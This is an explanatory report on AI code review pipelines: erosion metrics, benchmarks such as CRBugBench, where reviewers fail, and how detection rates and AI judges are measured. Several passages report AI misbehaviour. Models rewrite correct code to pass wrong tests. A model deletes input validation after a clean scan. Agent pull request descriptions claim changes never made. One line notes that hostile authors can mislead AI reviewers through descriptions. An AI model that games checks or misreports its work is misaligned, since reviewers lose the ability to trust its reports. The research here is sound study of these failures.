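Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the invoice program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, which gives it a weight of 200, and ten small functions that weigh 20 each. Erosion is then 50 percent. If an agent adds five branches and 44 lines to the big function, its weight rises to 300 and erosion rises to 60 percent. If the agent puts the same code in a new function instead, erosion falls to about 45 percent.

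Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs through a problem, compared with 53 percent of 473 Python repositories written mostly by people, where the increases were also smaller. The average number of highly complex functions in the agents' programs grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Agents told to avoid common bad habits started with better code, but in most cases it still deteriorated.

This experiment had no reviewer and added a feature at every stage, so it doesn't show what three rounds of repairs do to one pull request. It applies more directly to a repository that agents extend for months. Each time, a code quality reviewer would see only five more branches in an existing function, probably rate that a suggestion at most, and let the change through.

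In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) asked GPT-4o to improve each of ten secure programs ten times in a row. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6 percent. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, and requests for better security led to 38. Nobody reviewed the code between rounds, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so current agents may well do better.

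Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar test with 24 small programs. With GPT-4o, 43.7 percent of the revision sequences had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. The figure was still 28.6 percent when the requests were for better security. With three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of serious vulnerabilities rose in 4 to 11 percent of sequences, but these figures exclude minor flaws and so aren't comparable with those for GPT-4o.

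The researchers then added a gate that rejected any revision for which a security scanner reported new vulnerabilities. By the scanner's count, no sequence got worse. But a separate AI reviewer, which looked for weakened defences that the scanner might miss, found more such problems after ten rounds in 20.8 percent of the sequences with the gate and 12.5 percent without it. In one example, a request to simplify the code led the model to delete a function that validated users' input, a change that no scanner rule covered.

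Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and made bolder changes. The difference could also be chance, since it amounts to eight sequences if each method ran on 96, as each model did in their other tests. Either way, the gate clearly failed to prevent this kind of damage. Their own system also recorded the important defensive code and rejected revisions that removed it, which reduced the figure to 2.1 percent.

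### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a round limit. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) observes that developers of repair tools often choose a small limit without evidence for it. *SAFEdit* (2026) stops after three rounds because earlier research found that further repairs brought diminishing returns and some harm.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports a stress test in which models repaired their own plans. The share of valid results rose from 45 to 87 percent after two rounds, then fell to 12 percent by the sixth. The researchers had deliberately introduced a mismatched prompt at the third round, so the test doesn't establish two rounds as the right limit for code, but it does show that the latest version may be far worse than an earlier one.

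What a loop does when it reaches its revision limit matters at least as much as how high the limit is. A loop that returns its last version may return a bad one. Chen and colleagues' system goes back to the last version that passed all its checks. If no version of a pull request has passed, it is safer to give a person the unresolved findings and the earlier versions.

A loop can also continue until a round produces no new findings. This saves rounds when the first version is good, but it depends on reviewers reporting nothing when no real problems remain. In Song's experiment, a second fresh review of unchanged text added 4.5 false alarms per item, so a loop that follows this rule strictly might never end. To avoid that, a team could count only findings above a certain severity, as Cloudflare's gate roughly does. The rule can also end a loop too early, as it did when the checker reported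 only one of four broken calls.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proposes ending the revision loop when the text is no longer changing or improving. Its measure of improvement was designed for written answers based on retrieved documents, so a team would need a different one for code.

Requiring new evidence addresses both false alarms and superficial repairs. Before a finding can block a change, the reviewer must supply a test that fails on the current version, and the author's revision must then pass it. For the invoice page, one test would log in as a customer and request someone else's invoice. A second test should check that customers can still download their own invoices, because otherwise deleting the page would count as a fix.

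*COBALT* (2026) finds that recent models still change correct programs to satisfy incorrect tests, so the author needs a way to challenge tests as well as review findings. Passing the tests also can't be the only condition for accepting a revision. When Chen and colleagues accepted every revision that passed the tests, hidden security problems increased in 22.9 percent of revision sequences. Findings about unclear names or missing documentation seldom have a test, so a team might send them to the author as suggestions that can't block the change.

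Some disagreements will remain after the author and reviewer have presented their evidence, and more discussion between the two models may not settle them. Song found that reviewers who saw an author's answers sometimes stopped looking at the work and criticised the answers instead. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were about the conversation. Telling the reviewers not to do this helped only slightly.

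A team can allow one exchange between the reviewer and the author, then escalate the finding to a person, along with the author's objection and any test results. If the dispute is about whether invoice numbers are too random to guess, the person needs to answer only that question. The answer should settle only that finding, because the rest of the submitted code may have changed since the first review.

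## Which defects AI reviewers miss

To learn what AI reviewers miss, researchers need defects that somebody else has already found. Yang and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 1,800 of them for CRBugBench, a benchmark they released in October 2026. Each task is a real pull request containing a bug that people confirmed and fixed. The researchers compared the standard and comprehensive review prompts on the 1,000 bugs that come from 98 open-source projects. The other 800 come from private code at one large company.

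### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

Human reviewers caught half of the open-source bugs before the code merged. To collect these bugs, the researchers gathered 1.4 million review threads from merged pull requests. They discarded comments by bots or the code's own author, as well as comments on files that weren't source code, then sampled from every period of each project's history. They used a language model to remove remarks about style, naming and other matters that weren't bugs. This left problems that a reviewer had pointed out and the author had fixed. The AI reviewer gets the code as it stood when the human reviewer commented.

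The other half reached the main codebase. For these, the researchers started with a later pull request that fixed a reported bug and worked backwards. They used Git, which stores a project's history, to find the commits that had last changed the lines the fix deleted or modified, then chose the pull request responsible for the largest share of those lines. The last change to a line may only have tidied it, so a language model then judged whether the chosen pull request had introduced the bug.

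This method probably undercounts bugs that consist of missing code, so they are likely to be rarer in this half of the benchmark than in real code. For example, if an engineer fixes the invoice page by only adding an ownership check, the fix changes no old lines that could be traced.

The researchers examined 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected from the available context. If that share holds across the 1,000 open-source tasks, about 75 of them are flawed, and even a perfect reviewer might score only about 92 percent.

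In each task, the agent gets the pull request's title and description, the diff, and a copy of the repository without its later history. Nobody tells it that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. The main score is the share of known bugs that appear among the first five findings, so it measures recall only for bugs that people eventually noticed.

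### How many bugs the agents caught

This table shows the top-five scores on the open-source tasks. Most of the averages and costs are calculated from the published figures for the two halves:

| Model | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
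| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | $0.24 |

Opus 4.6 is only about five months older than Opus 5, so detection improved quickly.

Every model did worse on the bugs found after merging than on those found in review. This makes sense, because a person had found the review bugs by reading the same change. The after-merge column is also more useful to a team that already has careful human review and wants to know what an AI reviewer would add. Even the best agent missed more than a third of the after-merge bugs.

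Longer reviews explain part of the improvement, but not all of it. Opus 4.6 reported just over two findings per review, and Opus 5 about six. If only the first finding counts, Opus 4.6 scores 36 percent and Opus 5 scores 42 percent, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 6. A pipeline that keeps only one or two findings per change would therefore lose much of Opus 5's advantage. But when the comprehensive prompt made Opus 4.8 write longer reviews, its average rose by about 6 points and was still 8 points behind Opus 5 with the standard prompt.

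More computation also improves detection. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, from low to maximum increased its detection rate from about 36 to 57 percent, at 23 times the cost.

### What makes a bug harder to catch

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a change or bug affects the chance of detection when the other features stay the same, and they report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the probability of catching a bug divided by the probability of missing it, so a 60 percent chance means odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.5 would halve these odds to 0.75, which is a chance of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43 percent.

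The last column here applies each published ratio to a bug that an agent would otherwise have a 60 percent chance of catching:

| Feature | Odds ratio | New chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| The change is one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.591 | 47% |
| The change is more mixed, for example code, tests and configuration together | 0.795 | 54% |
| The change fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 44% |
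| The bug affects usability instead of basic function | 0.454 | 41% |
| The bug is severe | 1.906 | 74% |
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 80% |

Several of these features can occur together. Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4, of catching a bug that is visible in the diff of a new feature. If the bug is not visible, the change is a bug fix, and the diff is one standard deviation larger, the odds become

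4 / 2.621 × 0.521 × 0.591 ≈ 0.47

The chance of detection is then only about 32 percent. This assumes that the features don't strengthen or weaken one another's effects.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing a bug fix focuses on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break. Every revision in a review loop is also a bug fix, so repeat reviews may have the same problem, although CRBugBench contains no repeat reviews. Agents may be weak at finding usability problems because their training and instructions direct them towards serious faults. If so, a team can partly correct this by explicitly asking for usability problems. Neither programming language nor repository size made a significant difference.

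AI reviewers may struggle with large changes partly because the bugs in them involve more files. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SecPRBench, a set of 265 changes that introduced security flaws into C, C++ and Rust projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models caught 69.6 percent of the flaws whose explanation involved one file, but only 38.5 percent of those whose explanation involved five or more. The drop was similar among diffs of about the same size, and the number of changed lines was only weakly associated with detection.

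The common advice to keep pull requests small helps when the changes are unrelated. For example, separating a rename from a new feature gives the reviewer less to read. But if an engineer splits one connected change across three pull requests, the reviewer still has to connect the pieces while seeing only one at a time.

### Bugs that are not visible in the diff

Whether a bug was visible in the diff had the largest effect of any feature in the table. A bug counts as not visible if a reviewer would need project knowledge, other files or a running program to recognise it.

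*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. Pytest skips virtual environments, the folders that hold a project's installed packages, so that it doesn't run the packages' own tests. A contributor changed it to identify these folders by Python's standard marker file, and the change passed review and merged. The regression surfaced 23 days later, when users of conda, a popular package manager, found Pytest collecting tests from installed packages because conda environments didn't contain that file. The diff didn't mention conda, so to catch the problem a reviewer had to know how conda worked or try it.

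Bugs that aren't visible in the diff are more common in CRBugBench's private half. Only 22.8 percent of bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source half. The private tasks come from two repositories that average more than 100,000 source files, while the open-source projects average about 3,000. Yang and colleagues tested four of the strongest models on the private code and found that performance fell by up to 25.5 percent. They don't specify whether the drop is in percentage points or relative. With a drop that large, a model that catches 60 percent of the open-source bugs would catch about 35 percent of the private ones in the first case and about 45 percent in the second.

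Adjusting for visibility alone explained only a fifth of the gap. Yang and colleagues think that large companies' code also depends on specialised knowledge absent from the models' training data. The models may also have seen some of the open-source bugs and their fixes during training, which would inflate their open-source scores. SecPRBench offers limited evidence on this. Its researchers could test five models on flaws fixed before and after the end of the models' training data. Four did several points worse on the later flaws, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Whatever the cause, a company with a large private codebase shouldn't expect its AI reviewer to match the open-source results.

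A reviewer also can't use code it has no access to. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug from March 2026. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn from then on, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug involved the interaction between Claude Code, Anthropic's API and the feature that handles the model's reasoning. Several human and automated code reviews missed it, as did unit and end-to-end tests, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

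Afterwards, Anthropic ran its Code Review product on the pull requests that caused the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the repositories it needed, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. By then the engineers knew which repositories mattered, which is much harder to judge when a change is new. A single bug also can't show how often extra repositories would help.

Two of the limitations Cloudflare lists for its own system also come from missing context. Its AI reviewers can miss a change's effects on other systems and the reasons behind a design. Cloudflare also lists bugs that depend on timing. The reviewers can notice when code lacks a lock to stop two operations from changing the same data at once, but not every way a system can deadlock, with operations stuck waiting for each other.

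AI reviewers may be able to catch more timing bugs than the list suggests. SecPRBench includes ten security flaws caused by concurrent operations. No model in an ordinary coding tool found more than six, but Claude Opus 5.5 found all ten when the researchers ran it in Anthropic's Defending Code system, a security review procedure that cost about ten times as much. Ten cases are too few to estimate a general detection rate.

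The last item on Cloudflare's list is large changes, which the company treats mainly as a cost problem because up to seven models may have to read a refactoring that touches 500 files. Its system warns when the coordinator's input exceeds half of the text the model can process at once. CRBugBench suggests that reviewers are also more likely to miss a bug in a large change, so the most expensive reviews may be among the least reliable.

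### What people notice more often

Yang and colleagues also compared agents with the people who originally reviewed the open-source changes, using odds ratios in which values above 1 favour people. People were better at catching maintainability problems (2.702), while agents were better at catching severe bugs (0.450) and reliability problems (0.591). The researchers conclude that people are better at keeping a codebase easy to maintain, and that agents search more persistently for subtle but serious faults.

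The benchmark's design may exaggerate this contrast. It counts a bug as caught by people if a reviewer commented on it before the merge, and as missed if it surfaced later. Users report programs that crash or lose data, but they seldom report that code is hard to maintain. A maintainability problem is therefore likely to enter the benchmark only if a reviewer caught it, while a severe bug that slipped past reviewers will probably be reported later and counted as missed.

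*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) also found that people and AI reviewers comment on different things. It classified the opening comments of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. More than 95 percent of the AI comments either suggested improvements to the code or reported defects. People also asked why the author had chosen an approach, discussed tests and explained how the project worked. A question can expose a defect that the person asking hasn't yet identified. For example, asking who should be able to open the invoice page might lead the engineer to realise that the page never checks who is opening it.

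People seem particularly good at noticing omissions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of AGENTS.md and other instruction files for coding agents. About a quarter of the human comments concerned something missing, compared with 5.4 percent of the AI comments, which were much more often about formatting. In a separate test, three AI reviewers received the same changes and the full repositories, and each raised less than 4 percent of the concerns people had raised. The gap is probably smaller for program code, because an instruction file has no tests to fail and whether it needs another rule depends largely on what the team wants. But the missing ownership check on the invoice page is a similar case, since the code runs without it and only someone who knows the company's intentions can be sure it belongs there.

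Among security flaws in SecPRBench, the models caught 73.1 percent of memory errors, such as writing beyond the end of a buffer, but only 51.5 percent of logic errors. A memory error breaks a rule that applies to every program, whereas recognising a logic error requires the reviewer to work out what the particular program should do.

### Where the reviews go wrong

Yang and colleagues tracked where reviews by six leading models failed. The agent opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of runs, reported a finding about that file in 80.2 percent, and identified the bug in 56.2 percent. In more than half of the misses, then, the agent reported a different problem in the same file. Claude Opus 5 commented on the faulty file in 91.9 percent of runs and identified the bug in 75 percent.

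AI reviewers have more trouble identifying a flaw than finding the file that contains it, which is usually part of the diff. In SecPRBench, 68 percent of misses came from reviews that reported something else in a file containing the flaw.

One of its cases is a nine-line change to curl, the data transfer program. The change left a request pointing to memory that the program would free when the connection closed, so the program could later use memory it no longer controlled. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported a leak, meaning the program failed to free the memory, and the three GPT models reported a logic error. An engineer who believed the reports of a leak would try to free the memory, which wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse.

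A reviewer may flag faulty lines but misdiagnose the defect, for example as a leak. A coordinator that checks the code for a leak may then correctly reject the finding, even if no other finding pointed to those lines.

Current models seem much worse at recognising defects than at repairing them. Patel and colleagues gave coding agents 212 real tasks in which the original developer's solution had contained a defect that was later fixed. On average, the agents completed the task and avoided the defect 14.8 percent of the time, but this rose to 91.2 percent when the researchers described the defect. Adding popular sets of code review instructions did not help the agents avoid more defects. The agents were writing code, so the 14.8 percent isn't a detection rate for reviewers. The results suggest, though, that a reviewer's main contribution is diagnosing the defect correctly, because the author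 can usually fix it from there.

Running the program can help agents diagnose defects, but they seldom do it. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7 percent of turns, compared with 6.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a few bugs that other models missed. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it retrieved about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code, which found the video's identifier on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. In another review, it installed development tools and built part of the program to prove that a required file was missing from the output.

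These are individual cases, and running code may not be the main reason for Opus 5's lead, since the model also worked for longer. Half of its reviews continued past turn 35, while half of GPT-5.6 Sol's had finished by turn 17. But longer work doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In SecPRBench, Claude Opus 5.5 generated about as much text when it missed a flaw as when it caught one of similar difficulty.

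### Believing the author

Some agents read the faulty line and accepted it because the author said it was correct. Yang and colleagues found a clear case in Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers for testing. The pull request's description and a comment in the code both explained what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it.

Suppose the owner of the online shop decides that an order of exactly 40 euros should also qualify for free delivery. The engineer writes "free delivery from 40 euros" in the description and again in a comment, but the code checks whether the total is greater than 40, so a customer who spends exactly 40 euros still pays for delivery. A reviewer may miss the error because the correct rule appears in both the description and the comment, and only one line of code contradicts it. Both statements come from the same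 engineer and express the same intention, so they don't confirm each other and aren't evidence of what the program does.

Existing code can mislead a reviewer in the same way. In a task from Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as its example of correct code and spent the review checking the rest of the file against it. Yang and colleagues found these cases among 20 tasks they studied closely, so we can't tell how often misplaced trust causes a reviewer to miss a defect.

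AI authors also write inaccurate pull request descriptions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and rated 1.7 percent of the descriptions as badly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand, and the most common fault, found in 45.4 percent of them, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made.

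The 1.7 percent figure probably underestimates how many descriptions could mislead a reviewer. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score based on simple clues, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. In a human-labelled sample, the score caught only about 55 percent of the badly inconsistent descriptions. It also cannot detect the Selenium error, where the description fits the files and the purpose of the change but one condition is wrong.

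Using several specialist reviewers doesn't necessarily protect a team from this mistake. At Cloudflare, they all read the same description, so one false sentence in it can influence every reviewer. Hostile authors can also exploit AI reviewers' trust in descriptions to mislead them.

Hiding the description would create a different problem, because a reviewer who doesn't know what the author intended can't notice that the code does something else. A team could instead have the reviewer write down what the code does before reading the description, and then compare the two. Bui's experiments give some reason to think the order matters. Agents protected correct work better when they recorded their claims before reading a complaint, though those agents were authors, not reviewers. For the shop, a simpler check is to place a test order for exactly 40 euros and see whether the customer pays for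 delivery.

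## How to measure whether a pipeline works

The easiest measures of an AI reviewer to collect are based on the findings it reports. At Anthropic, engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of findings as incorrect, and the share of pull requests that get substantive comments has risen from 16 to 54 percent since the company introduced its reviewer. Engineers at Cloudflare rarely override their system. GitHub uses survey answers and thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to improve Copilot's reviews, according to its *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. None of these measures gets worse when the reviewer misses a defect, because engineers can only rate, dispute or override the findings it reports.

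A team that judges reviewers by developers' complaints may keep the worse one. Suppose a month's changes contain 50 serious defects. One reviewer reports five of them and nothing else. Another reports 35 of them, along with 15 false alarms. The first misses 45 defects, but developers find no mistakes in its reports. The second misses only 15, but 30 percent of its findings are wrong, so it draws more complaints.

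### Useful comments, few defects

Pereira and colleagues measured the quality of the comments and the defects missed. They built their benchmark, CR-Bench-v2, from SWE-Bench, a widely used collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects and the changes that fixed them. A language model first discarded the bugs that more careful review could not have prevented. The researchers then traced each remaining bug through Git's history, much as for CRBugBench, and kept it only if they could trace it to a single pull request. This left 584 of 2,294 cases. They tested the reviewers on a subset of 174 from SWE-Bench's human-checked part, 63 of them from the web framework Django.

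The detection rate is the share of these pull requests in which at least one comment identifies the known bug. The usefulness rate is the share of all comments that identify the bug or make another valid point. A sensible remark about style counts as useful, so a reviewer can score well on usefulness without finding any of the bugs.

Each model reviewed the changes once in a single pass and once with self-critique. The figures are averages over three AI judges:

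| Reviewer | Bugs found, single pass | Bugs found, self-critique | Useful comments, single pass | Useful comments, self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | not tested | 78.0% | not tested |

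Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, made useful comments 78 percent of the time but found only about 14 of the benchmark's 174 labelled bugs. A developer reading its comments would have had little reason to suspect that it had missed so many. Some of the comments may have identified other real bugs, since the benchmark labels only one per pull request, but GPT-5.2 was measured with the same limitation and found more than three times as many of the labelled bugs.

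Self-critique raised detection by 4 to 10 percentage points, though GPT-5.2's gain could be due to chance. The second-pass instructions told the model that it had probably missed important bugs and should keep doubtful findings. The self-critique procedure also used more detailed first-pass instructions than the single-pass reviews did, which may explain part of the gain.

Because the best rate was about a third, Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not control merges. But that rate is a poor guide to current agents. The four models worked from the diff and could not open other files or run code, and two of them are small models with downloadable weights.

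### Why detection rates differ so much

Other tests give very different rates. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared eight models with human reviewers on 100 open-source pull requests. Given only the diff and a short summary, the models raised 21 to 31 percent of the issues that the human reviewers had raised, according to the paper's results table, though its abstract gives the lower figure as 15 percent. Four review tools scored between 20 and 32 percent on c-CRAB, the benchmark introduced in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

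*ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's own benchmark, which combines representative pull requests with known problems from several sources. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports the most recent figures for Copilot, apparently from this benchmark, in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*. With a budget of three dollars, Copilot caught 61.3 percent of critical bugs, and 66.2 percent when it mixed models. Claude Opus 5's average on CRBugBench was higher, at about 72 percent.

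The spread is partly due to the age of the models, since the eight that Kumar tested include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024. Each model also had to answer in one call from a fixed text of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), while the agents in CRBugBench could search the whole repository.

All eight models Kumar tested scored lower when their input included surrounding code and tests as well as the diff and summary. Kumar therefore advises teams to provide only the diff. That advice probably doesn't apply to agents that choose what to read, since OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewer did better with access to the repository. Kumar's scores also combine detection with penalties for invented problems and repetition, so the lower scores may not mean the models found fewer real problems.

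The source of the known defects matters at least as much. SWE-PRBench and c-CRAB both start from comments by human reviewers, which include opinions about design and documentation as well as bugs. For c-CRAB, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues collected 1,313 comments and used a language model to select those with a concrete complaint. For each complaint, the model then wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed after the real fix. To score a review tool, the researchers give its review to a coding agent, which revises the code without seeing the test. The tool gets credit if the revised code passes the test.

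The final set has 234 comments from 184 pull requests. Human reviewers score 100 percent by construction, because the researchers discarded every comment that the coding agent could not turn into a passing revision.

Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code. The other 192 check the source text or structure for the expected change, so a tool can detect a defect and still fail the test. In one case, a change to PostHog, an analytics program, limited a database field to 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a field type without such a limit. Claude Code's reviewer also flagged that long names might not fit, but suggested a higher limit. The test checks for the field type the human requested, so the tool gets no credit.

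Zhang, Ruan and colleagues defend this strictness, arguing that only the human's suggestion fully solves the problem. The test is too strict for a team that wants to know whether a reviewer noticed the defect. Two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84 percent useful. The tools were mostly making valid points that the human reviewers had not made.

Benchmarks also differ in difficulty. *AACR-Bench* (2026) has 1,505 expert-checked comments, some written by people and some by models, and a reviewer could make half of them after seeing only the changed section of code. The same reviewer would probably score lower on a company's private code than on this benchmark, because far fewer bugs there are visible in the diff.

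Detection rates also depend on how much a reviewer may write. Kumar asked for four to six issues per pull request. In c-CRAB, Claude Code wrote 7.3 comments per pull request and passed 32.1 percent of the tests, while OpenAI's Codex wrote 1.8 and passed 20.1 percent. But both passed 16 of the 42 tests that run the code, so Claude Code's extra comments raised its score only on the structural tests. Strict instructions such as Airbnb's probably also lower detection rates.

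### How reliable is an AI judge?

Somebody has to decide whether a comment describes the known defect, and in most of these tests that is another language model. Pereira and colleagues had three models judge the same set of GPT-5.2's single-pass comments, each with three versions of the instructions:

| Judge | Useful, balanced | Useful, strict | Useful, lenient | Bugs found, balanced | Bugs found, strict | Bugs found, lenient |
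|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 38.2% | 44.0% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 35.4% | 31.0% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.8% | 41.1% | 15.4% | 29.3% | 21.8% | 26.4% |

One judge rated 99.1 percent of the comments useful, while another judge with different instructions rated 15.4 percent of the same comments useful. Despite their name, the "lenient" instructions produced much lower usefulness rates than the "balanced" ones. The balanced instructions told the judge to reject a comment only if it was really annoying or unhelpful, which probably made them the most generous of the three sets.

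The detection rate varied much less, from 21.8 to 31.0 percent, because whether a comment describes a particular bug is a narrower question than whether it is useful. For Gemini Code Assist, the usefulness rate ranged from 58.1 to 98.1 percent across the three judges, while the detection rate ranged only from 7.5 to 8.6 percent. Its low detection rate is therefore much more reliable than the 78 percent figure.

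People find this kind of judging hard too. When three experts labelled 60 comments as identifying the bug, making another valid point, or being noise, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 48 to 75 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the experts' majority label on 71.7 percent of the comments.

Kumar reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

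κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kumar relabelled 30 of the judge's decisions, ten from each of three categories, and agreed with 25. Chance alone would produce agreement on a third of them, so

κ = (0.833 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.75

This usually counts as substantial agreement, but 30 decisions are very few. When a second model judged 127 comments, its agreement with the first was lower, at 0.616.

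A team comparing two reviewers should use the same judge and instructions for both, and have people relabel a sample of the judge's decisions. It shouldn't compare usefulness rates from different studies.

### When vendors test their own tools

In July 2025, Greptile tested five AI reviewers, including its own, on 50 pull requests from five open-source projects, each pull request containing one known bug. Greptile's *AI Code Review* (2025) reports that the company's tool caught 41 of the 50 bugs, or 82 percent, compared with 58 percent for Cursor and 54 percent for Copilot. The catch rate ignored false alarms, so commenting on everything would not have lowered a tool's score.

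Augment Code, a competitor of Greptile, later ran its own test on the same five projects, and Greptile's tool scored 45 percent. Jai (2026) compares the two results in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. Jai writes for DeepSource, which also sells AI code review and publishes its own benchmark. Jai discloses this interest in the article.

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 95 percent confidence interval for 41 out of 50 is about 69 to 90 percent. But the two tests had different answer keys. Augment described its set of problems as an expanded and corrected version of Greptile's. Jai also doesn't say whether the 45 percent is recall or an F1 score, the measure Augment used for its own result of 59 percent.

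In Jai's survey, every vendor that published a benchmark ranked first on it. This could happen without cheating, because the company that designs a test chooses the projects, decides which bugs count and sets the rules for partial matches, and it knows what its own tool is good at.

The answer key can also come from AI models. Jai says that Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 wrote the reference comments for Entelligence's *The 2026 AI Code Review Benchmark*, and the company's reviewers then checked them. A bug that all three models miss never enters such a key, so the test can't detect misses that AI reviewers share.

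Human-written answer keys are also incomplete. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that several independent attempts to list the problems in the same 50 pull requests each found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that there were few left to find. Recall measured against one such list therefore leaves out an unknown number of defects.

Another way to measure a pipeline is to observe what developers do after a review. A team led by the company Martian, including researchers from Greptile and Augment, has done this for more than 500,000 public pull requests reviewed by 18 tools. Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that developers acted on. Recall is the share of developers' post-review fixes that the tool had suggested. A defect that nobody noticed affects neither figure. The default analysis also leaves out pull requests with no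 human activity after the AI's review, which make up more than half of the total.

For 11 tools, the researchers could compare these rankings with results on the 50 pull requests that experts had labelled. The precision rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69, but the recall rankings did not reliably agree.

CodeRabbit claimed that it had the highest recall in Martian's results and therefore finds more real bugs than any other tool (Nakatsugawa, 2026, *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得*). The data support only the weaker claim that CodeRabbit had raised a larger share of the issues that developers went on to fix.

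### Airbnb's method

A company can avoid borrowed answer keys by using its own past failures. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested Airbnb's security reviewer in five steps:

1. They took confirmed vulnerabilities from the company's records and kept those that a change to the application's code had fixed.
2. They used each fix as a check on the data. A vulnerability should be in the code just before the fix merges and gone just after. A language model examined both versions, and the researchers dropped any case in which it didn't clearly find the flaw before and its absence after. This left 49 cases.
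3. They traced vulnerabilities to the pull requests that had introduced them. An AI assistant proposed candidates and one of the researchers checked them by hand, which left 40 cases.
4. They ran the reviewer on each of those pull requests, and separately had it audit the repository as it stood just before each fix. It never saw the vulnerability report.
5. A separate judge, GPT-5.5, compared the reviewer's findings with the report and decided whether acting on them would have substantially reduced the problem. It could answer yes, no or unknown.

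These are the results after one round of automatic changes to the reviewer's instructions:

| Model | Found in pull requests | 95% interval | Found in repository audits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 40 (57%) | 42–72% | 33 of 49 (67%) | 53–79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18–45% | 34 of 49 (69%) | 56–81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (18%) | 9–32% | 22 of 49 (45%) | 32–59% |

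The intervals are wide because the samples are small, and each result comes from a single run. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found only one difference that chance could not easily explain: GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on pull requests before the instructions changed.

The best rates, 57 and 69 percent, also come from a test that had been used to revise part of the reviewer's instructions. Another model read the reports of the vulnerabilities the reviewer had missed and suggested better instructions, and the researchers then scored the reviewer on the same cases. Instructions revised this way can help with those particular flaws without helping with others. The researchers had no separate test set to check for this, so they stopped after one round. Sonnet's audit score was slightly higher before the changes, at 71 percent.

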